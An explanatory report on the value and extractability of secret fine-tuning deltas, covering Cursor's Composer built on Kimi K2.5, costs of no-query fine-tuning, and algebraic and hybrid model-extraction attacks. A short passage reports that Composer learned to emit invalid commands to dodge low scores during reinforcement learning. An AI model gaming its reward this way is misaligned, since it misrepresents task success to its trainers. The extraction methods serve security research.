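New facts take up more room in an adapter than a new format does. A 17 MB adapter can't store more than 17 MB of information, and in practice stores much less, so it could not hold a large company's document archive. Fine-tuning can still add some knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. A copy they had first fine-tuned for multi-step reasoning learned to use the new facts better than the original model did. If such facts exist only in the owner's files, a competitor can't buy them,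 and a delta that contains them may be very expensive to replace.

### What Cursor added to Kimi K2.5

Cursor's Composer models are the best-documented commercial case of a large delta. After Composer 2 appeared in March 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot confirmed that Cursor was using its Kimi K2.5 model under a commercial agreement (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

Two results in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* suggest that the delta is not purely superficial. Cursor's researchers gave a smaller model three different amounts of continued pretraining on code, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code gained more from the reinforcement learning. The researchers also tracked best-of-K performance, which counts a problem as solved if any of K attempts succeeds. Reinforcement learning raised both the average score and best-of-K.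 If it had only made the model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find, best-of-K would have stayed flat.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot reported it | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

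On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of bug-fixing tasks, Composer 2 beat Kimi by 8.6 points when both ran in Cursor's harness, the software that gives a coding model its instructions, files and tools. Against Moonshot's own figure for Kimi, the lead was 0.7 points. Nearly all of the improvement on that test could come from a better fit between model and harness. If so, a competitor with a harness that suits Kimi would have little reason to want the delta. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, a lead of about 11 points remained.

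The biggest gain was on Cursor's private benchmark. Its tasks come from the company's own engineers, who tend to give short, vague instructions for large changes. The median task description has 390 characters, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code. Cursor also trained Composer in the harness customers use. The 25-point lead is good evidence that the delta makes Cursor's product better, but weaker evidence that the weights would be worth as much to a company with a different product.

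A competitor would need a very large budget to repeat the training behind Composer 2.5, even with the same data. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, this version has the same backbone as the previous one, and 85% of the computing behind it went into Cursor's own training. Usually, the public part takes most of the computing. On a harder edition of CursorBench, the score rose from 52.2% to 63.2%.

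The changes from each training step still took up little storage. Cursor's reinforcement learning adjusts all of the model's roughly one trillion weights, but the difference between successive versions compresses to a handful of gigabytes, or a few hundredths of a bit per weight. The replacement cost comes from the computing and data needed to find thousands of such changes, regardless of their size.

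### Data, evaluations and the product

Cursor published its training method in some detail, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed. In an interview that Sequoia Capital published, Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure, attributed Composer's quality to specialization. They said that a model's weights have limited capacity and that Composer can devote all of it to software engineering in Cursor.

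Customers supply the training data for this specialization. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current model, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the result and releases it. In a comparison on live users of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.3%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1%.

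A thief who copied the weights would have one version from this series and no way to produce the next. They would also lack the experience that went into designing the rewards. At first, Cursor discarded training examples in which the model issued an invalid command. The model then learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting such commands as failures. A company that trained its own copy would have to discover problems like this itself.

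The argument that private data, evaluations and product integration hold more value than weights fits Cursor well, because the company has a constant stream of users whose behaviour shows whether an answer was good. It fits less well for the owner of a finished ticket sorter who collected the labelled tickets once and doesn't plan to retrain, since the adapter and the dataset are most of what that owner has to protect.

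### When a better backbone appears

A delta works only with the backbone it was trained on, so an owner who moves to a new backbone has to train again. LoRA's matrices have to match the dimensions of the layers they modify, and even when they do, another model's internal features mean different things.

Cursor reached that point within months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in July 2026, less than four months after Composer 2, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, a model trained alongside Cursor. The two companies released Grok 4.6 in August and then Grok 4.7, which Cursor describes as having a new and larger base. They are also training a bigger model from scratch, using what Cursor's page calls "our combined data and training techniques". Cursor can reuse the data and techniques on a new base, but not the Kimi delta.

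SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in the same August (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). The price also covered customers, staff, data and software, so it doesn't show what the weights alone were worth. Cursor (2026) said it made the deal to get access to computing power for stronger models. In November the product became Grok Build but kept Cursor's agent harness (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). The harness has now stayed in use through changes to both the backbone model and the brand.

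The older delta still has some value, because a customized model can lose its lead in quality and remain the cheaper way to do routine work. Cursor still offers Composer 2.5 as its most price-efficient coding model, at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* lists the newer model at $2 and $6.

A delta can also help train its successor. For Grok 4.6, the developers had Grok 4.5 produce worked examples, filtered out the bad ones and trained the new model on the rest. An owner moving to a new backbone can do the same with the old customized model, and so can a thief who has stolen that model, without seeing the private data used to train it.

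## Can an attacker fine-tune the public backbone without touching the secret?

A TEE can't stop a competitor from training a separate adapter on the same backbone. The competitor never queries the owner's model, so the owner has no suspicious account to block and no traffic to mask. The competitor's adapter may be worse than the owner's, and secrecy can protect at most that difference.

### The no-query baseline

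Let o be the owner's score on some test, and b the best score that an attacker can reach with their own data and no queries. Secrecy can protect at most o − b. If the attacker can also query the hidden model, and a copy made that way scores q, then hiding the weights denies them only

o − max(b, q)

Suppose a new TEE design reduces the accuracy of stolen copies from 93%, the same as the owner's model, to 80%. If a thief could reach 90% by training on public data, the design lowers the accuracy available to them by 3 points rather than 13, because they would use the 90% model instead of the stolen copy.

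How accurate a model an attacker can train without the secret depends on their data and budget, so a fair test gives them the same backbone and whatever examples a real competitor could get. The substitute in AegisGuard's copying test was about 39% accurate, which would be a good result for an attacker who could reach only 20% alone but a poor one for an attacker who could reach 60%.

Jagielski and colleagues used a baseline of this kind in 2019, when they simulated the theft of an image classifier that its developer had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They counted the attack as a success only if the copy outperformed a model trained directly on the labels of ImageNet, a standard research dataset. Later studies have often compared attacks with one another instead, as *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of 47 papers on model stealing, recommends. This comparison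 shows which attack is better, but not whether the queries gained anything over training alone. Only 18 of the 47 papers state which weights the substitute started from, and nine of those trained it from scratch. Starting from scratch puts the attacker at a disadvantage that a public backbone would remove.

### A secret adapter and a local one

*VeilTune* includes a no-query baseline for secret LoRA adapters. The attacker is a company that lends its labelled data to the adapter's owner for training. The company also attacks the training protocol, but for the baseline it trains a "local model" on its own examples without the owner's help. Both sides use RoBERTa-large, a public language model from 2019.

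The local model got 16 labelled examples per class and 300 training steps. The owner had first trained the secret adapter on 4,000 other examples, or 1,905 for RTE, and then for another 1,000 steps on the company's examples. Yelp is a test of sentiment like SST-2, AG News sorts articles into four topics, and RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another. With ordinary gradient-based training of the secret adapter, the results were:

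| Task | Examples for the local model | Local model's accuracy | Secret adapter's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 32 | 86.4% | 90.4% | 90.6% |
| Yelp | 32 | 90.8% | 95.0% | 92.2% |
| AG News | 64 | 86.8% | 90.6% | 89.8% |
| RTE | 32 | 65.1% | 76.8% | 72.4% |

On the first three tasks, the local model trained on a few dozen examples and scored within about four points of the secret adapter, which had trained on at least sixty times as many. Four points can still matter to a customer. On Yelp, the secret adapter made little more than half as many mistakes as the local model. On RTE, where guessing gets about half the answers right, the secret adapter led by almost 12 points.

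Agreement with the secret adapter shows how much an attack adds to the baseline of local models. On SST-2, Yelp and AG News, copies extracted from the protocol's internal values agreed with the adapter on at least 93.9% of inputs, while no local model exceeded 92.2%. Those two figures come from different tasks, and within a single task extraction added roughly 4 to 9 percentage points. On RTE, it added 11 to 21 points, raising agreement from at most 72.4% to between 82.9% and 93.0%.

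The local model's agreement may be higher than a stranger's would be, because the owner had also trained the secret adapter on the local model's examples. If the two SST-2 models made their mistakes independently, they would agree on

0.864 × 0.904 + 0.136 × 0.096 ≈ 79%

of inputs, not 90.6%. They evidently make many of the same mistakes. The shared examples could explain this, but so could the shared backbone, or sentences that are hard for any model. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

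### How many examples a competitor needs

Simple classification needs very few labelled examples. In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) varied the number from ten to the full dataset on eight tasks. They used LoRA to tune two public 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Zephyr, to follow each task's instructions. With ten examples, the tuned models performed nearly as well as with the full dataset. The models' prompts also included worked examples, which accounted for most of the remaining variation.

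The older and much smaller models BERT and RoBERTa had to learn more from the labels, so their results show which tasks are harder. They needed 30 to 40 labelled examples to overtake the best general model given only a prompt on the four tasks that sort text by topic or purpose. They needed about 350 to do so on tasks that judge sentiment, paraphrase or grammar, and 4,250 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Some general models had probably seen some of these datasets in pretraining.

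LoRA can also need more examples than full fine-tuning. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (2025), a rank-4 adapter for labelling parts of speech kept improving between 16 and 256 examples, while full fine-tuning did well with 16. The LoRA model lost other skills as it learned, though this wouldn't matter to a competitor who only wants a part-of-speech tagger. By 512 examples, its accuracy on an unrelated question-answering task had fallen below 20%.

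Models fine-tuned for business tasks that require written answers improve with more training examples. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) used data from four customers of Baseten, a company that trains and hosts models. When they increased two of these datasets from 5,000 to 15,000 examples, the prediction error on held-out answers fell for all three model sizes they tried, by an amount that depended mostly on the dataset. A competitor with a third of the owner's examples would therefore probably get a somewhat worse model, in line with the power law Raghavendra and colleagues found.

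Knowing how to train gives the owner little advantage, because anyone can copy good settings from a paper by O'Neill and colleagues. They found that a learning rate of 0.001 was close to the best for LoRA on every model from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, in both the Qwen3 and Llama families. Rank 64 was enough, and more than two passes through the data did not improve the answers. With these settings, LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

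Training is cheap too. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) reports two LoRA runs on Qwen3 8B with a single A800 data-centre GPU. One took 17 minutes on 2,853 short examples, and the other took 89 minutes on 2,035 longer ones. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the runs would cost about 60 cents and $3.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also fail completely. *Evolutionary Context Search for Automated Skill Acquisition* (2026) reports an attempt to train Qwen3 8B to write programs in CuTeDSL, a specialised language for GPUs, from 117 examples of about 16,000 tokens each. The researchers tried five learning rates, and every version scored zero on the test. They blame the small number of long, varied examples. But the gradients, which determine how training changes each weight, were enormous from the start and soon became undefined. This can also indicate a faulty setup, so a more careful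 competitor might have done better. The researchers switched to putting relevant reference material in the prompt, which also requires no access to an owner's adapter.

### Training on examples written by another model

A competitor without task data can use a general model to generate some. For image tasks, class names may be enough. *StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) generates images from them and assigns the initial labels without querying the owner's model.

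Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, tested how well synthetic data can replace human examples. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a few human examples and a set of source texts, and had it write claims to verify or questions to answer. They then trained Llama 3 8B with LoRA on various mixtures of human and synthetic examples, keeping the total number fixed. On most of their eight datasets, replacing 90% of the human examples made little difference, but replacing the last 10% caused a large drop in performance. Adding 125 human examples to an otherwise synthetic set of 5,000 reliably helped.

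They also calculated how many synthetic examples would do the work of 200 human ones. First they trained on synthetic sets of different sizes x and fitted the curve

y = a₀ + a₁ log x

to the scores y. If a synthetic set with 200 human examples added scores y*, the purely synthetic set that would match it has size

exp((y* − a₀) / a₁)

For WANLI, a dataset about whether one statement follows from another, the difference averaged 17,671 additional synthetic examples. For FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the median was 237. For FairyTaleQA, a dataset of questions about children's stories, the average was over 280,000. Ashok and May read this as a sign that human data may add something synthetic data can't.

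GPT-3.5 Turbo is far behind current general models, so a competitor today might get better examples from a newer one. But the choice of model may not matter much, since Ashok and May saw the same pattern with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Even a large number of synthetic examples can be affordable. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic data at equal cost. They trained LoRA adapters on three public backbones, using pairs of answers with the better one marked. A public model with 8 billion parameters wrote the synthetic pairs, and a larger model chose the better answer in each. A synthetic pair cost about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summarization, compared with an estimated $1.30 for a human example. At the helpfulness prices, $200 buys about 19,600 synthetic examples or 153 human ones. If those prices held for WANLI,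 the 17,671 synthetic examples would cost about $180, less than the $260 for the 200 human examples they replace.

Most of the gain from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent. After that, results levelled off or got slightly worse, probably because a single model had written all the examples. At every budget where Banerjee and colleagues tested both kinds, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. Human data overtook it only on helpfulness, at $13,000, for two of the three backbones.

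Training on a small amount of human data sometimes made the model worse. Before any training, Qwen 2.5 7B's summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time. After training on 230 human examples, they won only 20% of the time, and the model needed about 6,000 examples, worth $7,800, to return to its original win rate.

Mixing the two sources generally didn't help either, which seems to contradict Ashok and May. The difference may come from the tests: Ashok and May scored answers against human-written ones, whereas Banerjee and colleagues used another AI model to judge which answer was better. So a few human examples are probably still worth buying for a competitor who needs correct answers, but one who needs pleasant summaries may not need any.

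### Tasks that depend on private material

A competitor can find plenty of film reviews and news articles, but hospital records are much harder to get. Even with hospital records, the owner's advantage depends on the form of the data. *ClinicRealm* (2024) compared ways of predicting whether patients would die or return to hospital. On doctors' written notes, general models such as DeepSeek-R1 did significantly better without fine-tuning than older BERT-type models fine-tuned for the task. On structured records, such as measurements over time, specialised models with ample labelled data were still the best. An outsider could therefore match a product that reads notes by prompting a general model, but would need thousands of patients' records to match one that uses structured data.

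In other cases, the hard part is reliably telling good answers from bad. O'Neill and colleagues produced their training examples by having a model draft an answer and an evaluator grade it and explain what was wrong, then repeating this until a draft passed. Baseten had built each evaluation with the customer. A competitor can use the same drafting model but doesn't know which drafts to keep without the customer's criteria. If a company made its examples this way, its evaluator may deserve as much protection as its adapter.

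Reinforcement learning often needs an environment in which a model can attempt tasks and receive scores. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that replicas of websites for training agents often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, two hundred would cost $4 million. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. Most competitors can't afford these sums, but more than 35 companies sell environments, so a rich competitor can buy similar training material, though not the customer reactions that Cursor trains on, which nobody sells.

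### Paying for labels or paying for queries

A competitor who has the raw inputs but not the answers can pay people to label them or send them to the owner's model. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, write the cost as

cost = n × (p + c)

where n is the number of examples, p the price of each label and c the cost of finding each input. For someone who queries the owner, p is the price of a query.

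Their example is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. Labelling them all at 4 cents each costs $2,400. An attack that generates its own pictures needs about 20 million queries, so it saves money only if a query costs less than $0.00012. An attacker with 3,000 real pictures could pay up to 80 cents per query without spending more than $2,400, but the copy would be much worse than the original. Even with a tenth of the training pictures, the attacker's model was 79.2% accurate, compared with 95.5% for the original. With half of them it reached 92.1%.

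Shafran and colleagues also trained copies on three kinds of labels: the owner's full probabilities, the owner's hard labels, and the true answers. When trained on the same inputs from the original training set, the copies learned at about the same speed and reached nearly equal accuracy. The owner's model was useful only as a source of labels, so the attacker could use whichever source was cheapest.

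For the company that sorts support tickets, the owner's model may well be a cheaper source of labels than people. Suppose the competitor already has 2,000 unlabelled tickets. People charge $2 per label, the owner charges one cent per query, and the backbone with a careful prompt costs a tenth of a cent per query. Training costs $100 in each case, which covers many attempts.

| Source of labels | Cost of 2,000 labels | Total with training | Labels that are right |
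|---|---|---|---|
| People | $4,000 | $4,100 | Nearly all |
| Owner's model | $20 | $120 | 93% |
| Backbone with a careful prompt | $2 | $102 | 85% |

Querying the owner's model saves the competitor $3,980 compared with hiring people. The owner can't raise the price enough to prevent this, because the customized model saves an honest customer only 8 cents per ticket compared with the prompted backbone, and the customer won't pay more than 8 cents extra for it. Even at 10 cents per query, 2,000 labels would cost only $200. At one cent, the competitor would need more than 400,000 queries before hiring people became cheaper.

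A competitor who wants to avoid the owner entirely can combine the other two sources. The prompted backbone labels all 2,000 tickets, and people check the 400 labels with the lowest confidence. This costs $902 in total, far less than the $80,000 a year that the owner's delta saves, although the result may be slightly less accurate.

Fine-tuning without queries becomes expensive when experts must label the data, which is why Shafran and colleagues name medical data as a likely exception to their argument. If a specialist charged $50 per scan and a query cost $1, labeling 2,000 scans would cost $100,000 with the specialist and $2,000 with queries, and the attacker would need to obtain the scans either way.

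## Can a secret head or low-rank update be calculated from the model's answers?

A competitor who uses the model's answers only as labels ignores some of the information in them. When a service gives a support ticket a 92% chance of being about billing, someone who knows the backbone can write an equation relating that probability to the secret weights. With enough equations, they may be able to solve for the weights instead of training a copy. This works perfectly for a one-layer head on an unchanged public backbone, but a LoRA adapter spread through a deep network is much harder to calculate.

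### Solving for a linear head

Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, worked out the attack for text classifiers. A public encoder, which serves as the backbone, computes a list x of n features, and the secret head turns them into one logit per class:

z = Ux + b

U has a row of n weights for each class, and b has one bias for each class. If the owner kept the encoder frozen, the attacker can run the same encoder themselves and compute the exact features the head received for each text they send.

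If the model produces n features, each class has n + 1 unknowns, and each query gives one linear equation for every class. So n + 1 queries are enough, however many classes there are. BERT-base produces 768 features, so 769 queries are enough.

Earlier algebraic attacks changed one input of a layer at a time and calculated each weight from the change in the output. That doesn't work here because the attacker would have to find a text whose features have exactly the chosen values. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues showed that the attacker only needs to know the features, not choose them. Almost any n + 1 different texts are enough, because random feature lists are practically never linearly dependent.

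Suppose that a classifier sorts reviews into positive and negative, and that its encoder produces only two features. From the probability p of "positive", the attacker calculates the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)):

| Features | Probability of "positive" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 62.2% | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 92.4% | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 37.8% | −0.5 |

The log-odds equal w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. The first row gives b = 0.5, the second gives w₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, and the third gives w₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. The attacker can now predict the service's answer to any review. For features (2, 1), the log-odds are 4 − 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, so the service will report 97.1%.

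The calculation also works with less convenient features. Reviews at (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3) would have log-odds of 1.5, 3.5 and −0.5. The first two differ only in x₁, so w₁ = 2. From the first to the third, x₂ rises by 2 and the log-odds fall by 2, so w₂ = −1. Substituting both weights into the first review gives b = 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5.

### What softmax hides

The owner's head has separate weights for "positive" and "negative", and the log-odds are the difference between the two logits. If the weights are (3, 1) with a bias of 1 for "positive" and (1, 2) with a bias of 0.5 for "negative", the attacker recovers only the differences, (2, −1) and 0.5. The missing information has no practical value, because shifting both logits by the same amount doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Every head with these differences therefore gives the same probabilities for every text.

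With more than two classes, the attacker sets the first class's weights and bias to zero and solves for the others:

log pᵢ − log p₁ = (uᵢ − u₁) · x + (bᵢ − b₁)

Here uᵢ is the row of U that belongs to class i.

Services usually round their probabilities, which makes the solution inexact. If the service in the example gave 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the attacker would calculate weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and a bias of 0.49. The attacker can reduce these errors by sending extra queries and using least squares to find the head that best fits all the answers. If the service returns only hard labels, each answer shows just whether the log-odds are above or below zero. The attacker then has no equations to solve and has to train on the labels instead.

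The same arithmetic applies to image models. A private head on a public image encoder, as in Gecko's chest X-ray example, would be open to this attack if the head were linear and the user could see its scores.

### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested the attack on SST-2 and on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With BERT-base, they got these results:

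| Task | Encoder | Queries | Original's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Frozen | 769 | 75% | 100% |
| SST-2 | Fine-tuned | 1,821 | 91% | 83% |
| MNLI | Frozen | 1,536 | 43% | 100% |
| MNLI | Fine-tuned | 3,456 | 83% | 44% |

With BERT, the attack worked perfectly only when the encoder was frozen. The copy then gave the same answer as the original on every test input, but freezing the encoder made the original much less accurate. It scored 43% on MNLI, where guessing among three answers gets about 33%, and few owners would sell such a model.

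Once the owner fine-tunes the encoder, the public version gives only approximate features, so the equations no longer hold exactly. Agreement fell to 44% on MNLI. It was 83% on SST-2, where guessing would get about half. In the *VeilTune* experiment described earlier, a local model trained on 32 examples agreed with the secret adapter on 90.6% of SST-2 inputs without any queries. That model had a larger and better backbone, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that algebra alone gains an attacker little when the encoder has changed.

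Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues varied the encoder's learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves its weights. As they raised it, the original model became more accurate and the copy's agreement with it fell steadily from 100%. The copy's accuracy rose slightly at first, presumably because the original was improving faster than the copy was diverging from it.

Ordinary queries worked best. Against the fine-tuned SST-2 model, 1,536 sentences from the task led to 81% agreement on real inputs, compared with 63% for the same number of random strings. An attacker therefore has no reason to send strange inputs that the owner might notice.

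### Combining algebra with training

For fine-tuned encoders, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues proposed a hybrid attack:

1. The attacker queries the service and trains a copy of the whole model, encoder and head, on the probabilities it returns.
2. They keep the trained encoder, whose features should be closer to the owner's than the public encoder's are, and discard the trained head.
3. They run the same inputs through the trained encoder and solve for a new head, using the answers they already have.

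The last step needs no extra queries. It can improve on the trained head because ordinary training is biased towards small weights, whereas least squares only minimises the fitting error.

They tried the attack on six encoders and three tasks, using Wikipedia sentences as queries. The number of queries was a tenth of the original's training set size, from 6,734 for SST-2 to 39,270 for MNLI. Compared with training alone, the hybrid attack raised accuracy in 16 of the 18 cases and agreement in 14, by an average of 0.7 percentage points each. The largest gain was for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. On MNLI, its accuracy rose from 61.3% to 64.3% and its agreement from 65.4% to 69.4%.

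With only about twice as many queries as features, the new head lowered accuracy in 10 of the 18 cases, probably because the encoder had not yet learned features close enough to the owner's for the equations to help. A copy of RoBERTa on AG News dropped from 90.1% to 81.1%. Even where the hybrid attack succeeded, nearly all of the copy's quality came from training.

### Why an adapter inside the network is harder

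The attack on a linear head works because the attacker knows the secret matrix's inputs and sees its outputs. A LoRA adapter on a single linear layer would be just as exposed, because the attacker could subtract the public Wx from the answer to get the adapter's contribution. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) shows that fitting LoRA to one such layer is the same problem as low-rank matrix sensing, a standard problem with good methods, but describes LoRA training in full language models as largely an open question.

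Someone who can see the values passed between layers, like the GPU operator in a split system, is in a similar position. *Origin Tracer* (2025) compares these values in a fine-tuned model with those in a candidate backbone, and uses linear algebra to find the rank of the difference.

A customer sees only the final answer of a deep network. They know what goes into the first adapted layer, but its output passes through many other operations before it affects the answer they see. They don't know the input to the last adapted layer, because the earlier adapters have changed it.

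A network with two layers of one weight each shows the difficulty. Both public weights are 1, and fine-tuning has added secret changes δ₁ and δ₂:

y = (1 + δ₂) · φ((1 + δ₁)x)

Here φ is the activation function that sets negative numbers to zero. If the input 1 gives the answer 6, the changes could be δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ = 2, because 2 × 3 = 6. They could also be δ₁ = 2 and δ₂ = 1, or infinitely many other pairs. More queries don't help, because for any input, all pairs of positive weights with a product of 6 give the same answer.

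Smoother activation functions can make some of these pairs distinguishable. But the attacker can't solve for δ₁ and δ₂ with linear algebra, because δ₁ is inside a nonlinear function and δ₂ multiplies the result. In a real model, the equations also contain attention, normalization and dozens of layers. The practical way to solve them is to start with a guess and adjust it until the outputs match, which is distillation. This may produce a good copy, but it isn't guaranteed to find the owner's weights.

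Language models can reveal a lot of information per query. A typical language model's last step multiplies its final features h by an output matrix to give a logit for every token in the vocabulary. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) uses the fact that the vocabulary is much larger than the number of features, so the logits occupy only a small part of the space they could fill. If the output matrix is public and the owner hasn't changed it, an attacker who sees all the logits can solve for h exactly.

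In a model with 4,096 features, every token then yields 4,096 numbers. The rank-16 adapter in the earlier example has about 8.4 million parameters, so roughly 2,000 tokens would supply as many equations as unknowns. The attacker may have enough information but still lack a method for solving the equations. A binary classifier gives only one number per answer, so the attacker would need more than eight million queries to get as many equations for the same adapter.

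The output matrix is easier to calculate. *Stealing part of a production language model* (2024) describes an attack that recovered the whole matrix, apart from some symmetries, of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. The attack didn't require knowing the backbone. But when the backbone is public and the adapter modifies only inner layers, it recovers a matrix that anyone can already download.

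### Many pairs of A and B

Even an attacker who somehow obtained the exact product BA could not work out the owner's A and B. For any invertible matrix R with r rows and r columns,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

At rank 1, R is a single number. For example, the column B = [2; 4] and the row A = [3 1] have the product [6 2; 12 4]. Halving B to [1; 2] and doubling A to [6 2] gives the same product. At rank 16, each adapted matrix has an R with 256 numbers that the attacker can't determine. For this reason, Yao and colleagues exclude recovering A and B from the goals of their attack.

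*TrustErase* (2026) reports the same effect in a simulated attack that tried to reconstruct a private matrix hidden inside published LoRA factors. The attacker's model fitted its training objective well but did not recover the true matrix.

This ambiguity does not protect the owner, because any pair with the right product works equally well on the public backbone. So failing to recover the original A and B is no evidence that the adapter is safe.

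The model's answers may not determine the product BA uniquely either. In attention, the query matrix Q and the key matrix K affect the scores only through their product KᵀQ. If the owner adapted both, many combinations of changes would give the same scores. But when the attacker knows K from the public backbone and knows that fine-tuning left it unchanged, KᵀQ normally determines the new Q.

### Exact recovery since 2021

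Later work has extended exact recovery from linear heads to other parts of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, proved that an attacker can calculate the parameters of a single attention layer with one head. (An attention head is one of several attention calculations that usually run side by side in a layer, and is unrelated to a task head.)

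The method is easy to follow when each token is a single number. The layer gives token x a value of vx and a score of wxq, where q is the last token. The attacker wants to find v and w. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

First they send the single token 1. It gets all the weight, so the output is v. Suppose this is 2. Then they send the tokens 2 and 1, whose values are 4 and 2 and whose scores are 2w and w. If the output is 3.5, the first token must have a weight of 0.75, because 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5. The log-odds of this weight equal the difference between the scores, so

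w = log(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10

When each token is a list of d numbers, the method needs d queries for the values and d² for the scores, or about 16.8 million in total for d = 4,096. If the score matrix has a low rank r, a different method needs only on the order of r × d queries.

Real attention layers have many heads, and customers see only their combined effect. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, separated the heads by repeating one token a varying number of times and observing how the output changed. For a known number of heads h, their algorithm uses exactly

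4hd² − 2h + 1

queries. With 32 heads and d = 4,096, that is about 2.1 billion queries for one layer.

Both attacks assume that the attacker can send any list of real numbers as a token, but a language model's customers can only send tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The proofs of exact recovery also require unrounded outputs and cover at most one transformer layer, whereas the Olmo 3 model in the earlier example has 32 layers.

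Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, attacked feed-forward blocks, which follow attention in each layer. They measured how a block's output curves as its input changes. Each neuron adds curvature only along the direction of its own weights, so combining many measurements reveals these directions. In small image classifiers, 8,193 queries recovered most of the directions closely. Hasan and Vassilev then trained the block's remaining parameters and put it back into the classifier, which agreed with the original on more than 92% of test images.

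The attacker in this experiment feeds inputs directly to the block and reads its raw output. An ordinary customer can't do that, but someone who controls the other half of a split model might. The attack uses 2d² + 1 queries, or 33.6 million for d = 4,096. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) covers another common type of block, also in isolation.

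*Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) tries to assemble partly recovered weights into a complete network. Several of its stages use gradients, hidden activations or the true weights of preceding layers. The model's answers contain none of these, so the paper calls its attack "assisted". A public backbone would give an attacker only approximate values for the preceding layers' weights, because the adapters have changed them.

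None of these attacks recovers a LoRA adapter in a deep model from the answers that a customer normally gets.

### What a comparison with the backbone reveals

Yao and colleagues tried to learn how the owner customized the backbone, not to recover the weights. Their method, VectorHijack-SR, sends the same inputs to the service and to a local copy of the public backbone, then subtracts one set of outputs from the other. It summarizes the differences in statistics such as their size, how often the top answer changes and how many independent directions they vary in. A classifier trained on models with known adapters then predicts which of four types of customization the owner used and, for a LoRA, whether its rank is low (up to 16), medium (up to 128) or high.

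When the service returned all its logits, the guesses were often right:

| Backbone and task | Type correct (25% by guessing) | Rank group correct (33% by guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 8 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 21 of 24 | 7 of 12 |
| DeBERTa-v3, MNLI | 12 of 18 | 4 of 9 |
| DeBERTa-v3, AG News | 15 of 18 | 8 of 9 |

The evidence for the adapter's type is fairly consistent, but the evidence for its rank varies with the task and backbone. The results in the second and third rows are statistically compatible with guessing. The method can also misidentify unfamiliar types of adapter with high confidence. Yao and colleagues tested a check meant to flag such types, but it missed all 15 cases of DoRA, a close relative of LoRA, and all 15 in which the owner had trained a LoRA and a head together.

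VectorHijack-SR did better at telling whether two services run the same adapter. Yao and colleagues compared true matches with pairs of LoRAs that had the same task, backbone and rank but came from separate training runs. The method reached an AUC of 0.940, meaning it ranked a random true match above a random non-matching pair 94% of the time. At a threshold that should catch 95% of true matches, it wrongly linked 10% of non-matching pairs. The final test had only five services, so the figures are uncertain. An owner could use the same comparison to look for stolen copies of an adapter, provided the suspect service reveals its logits.

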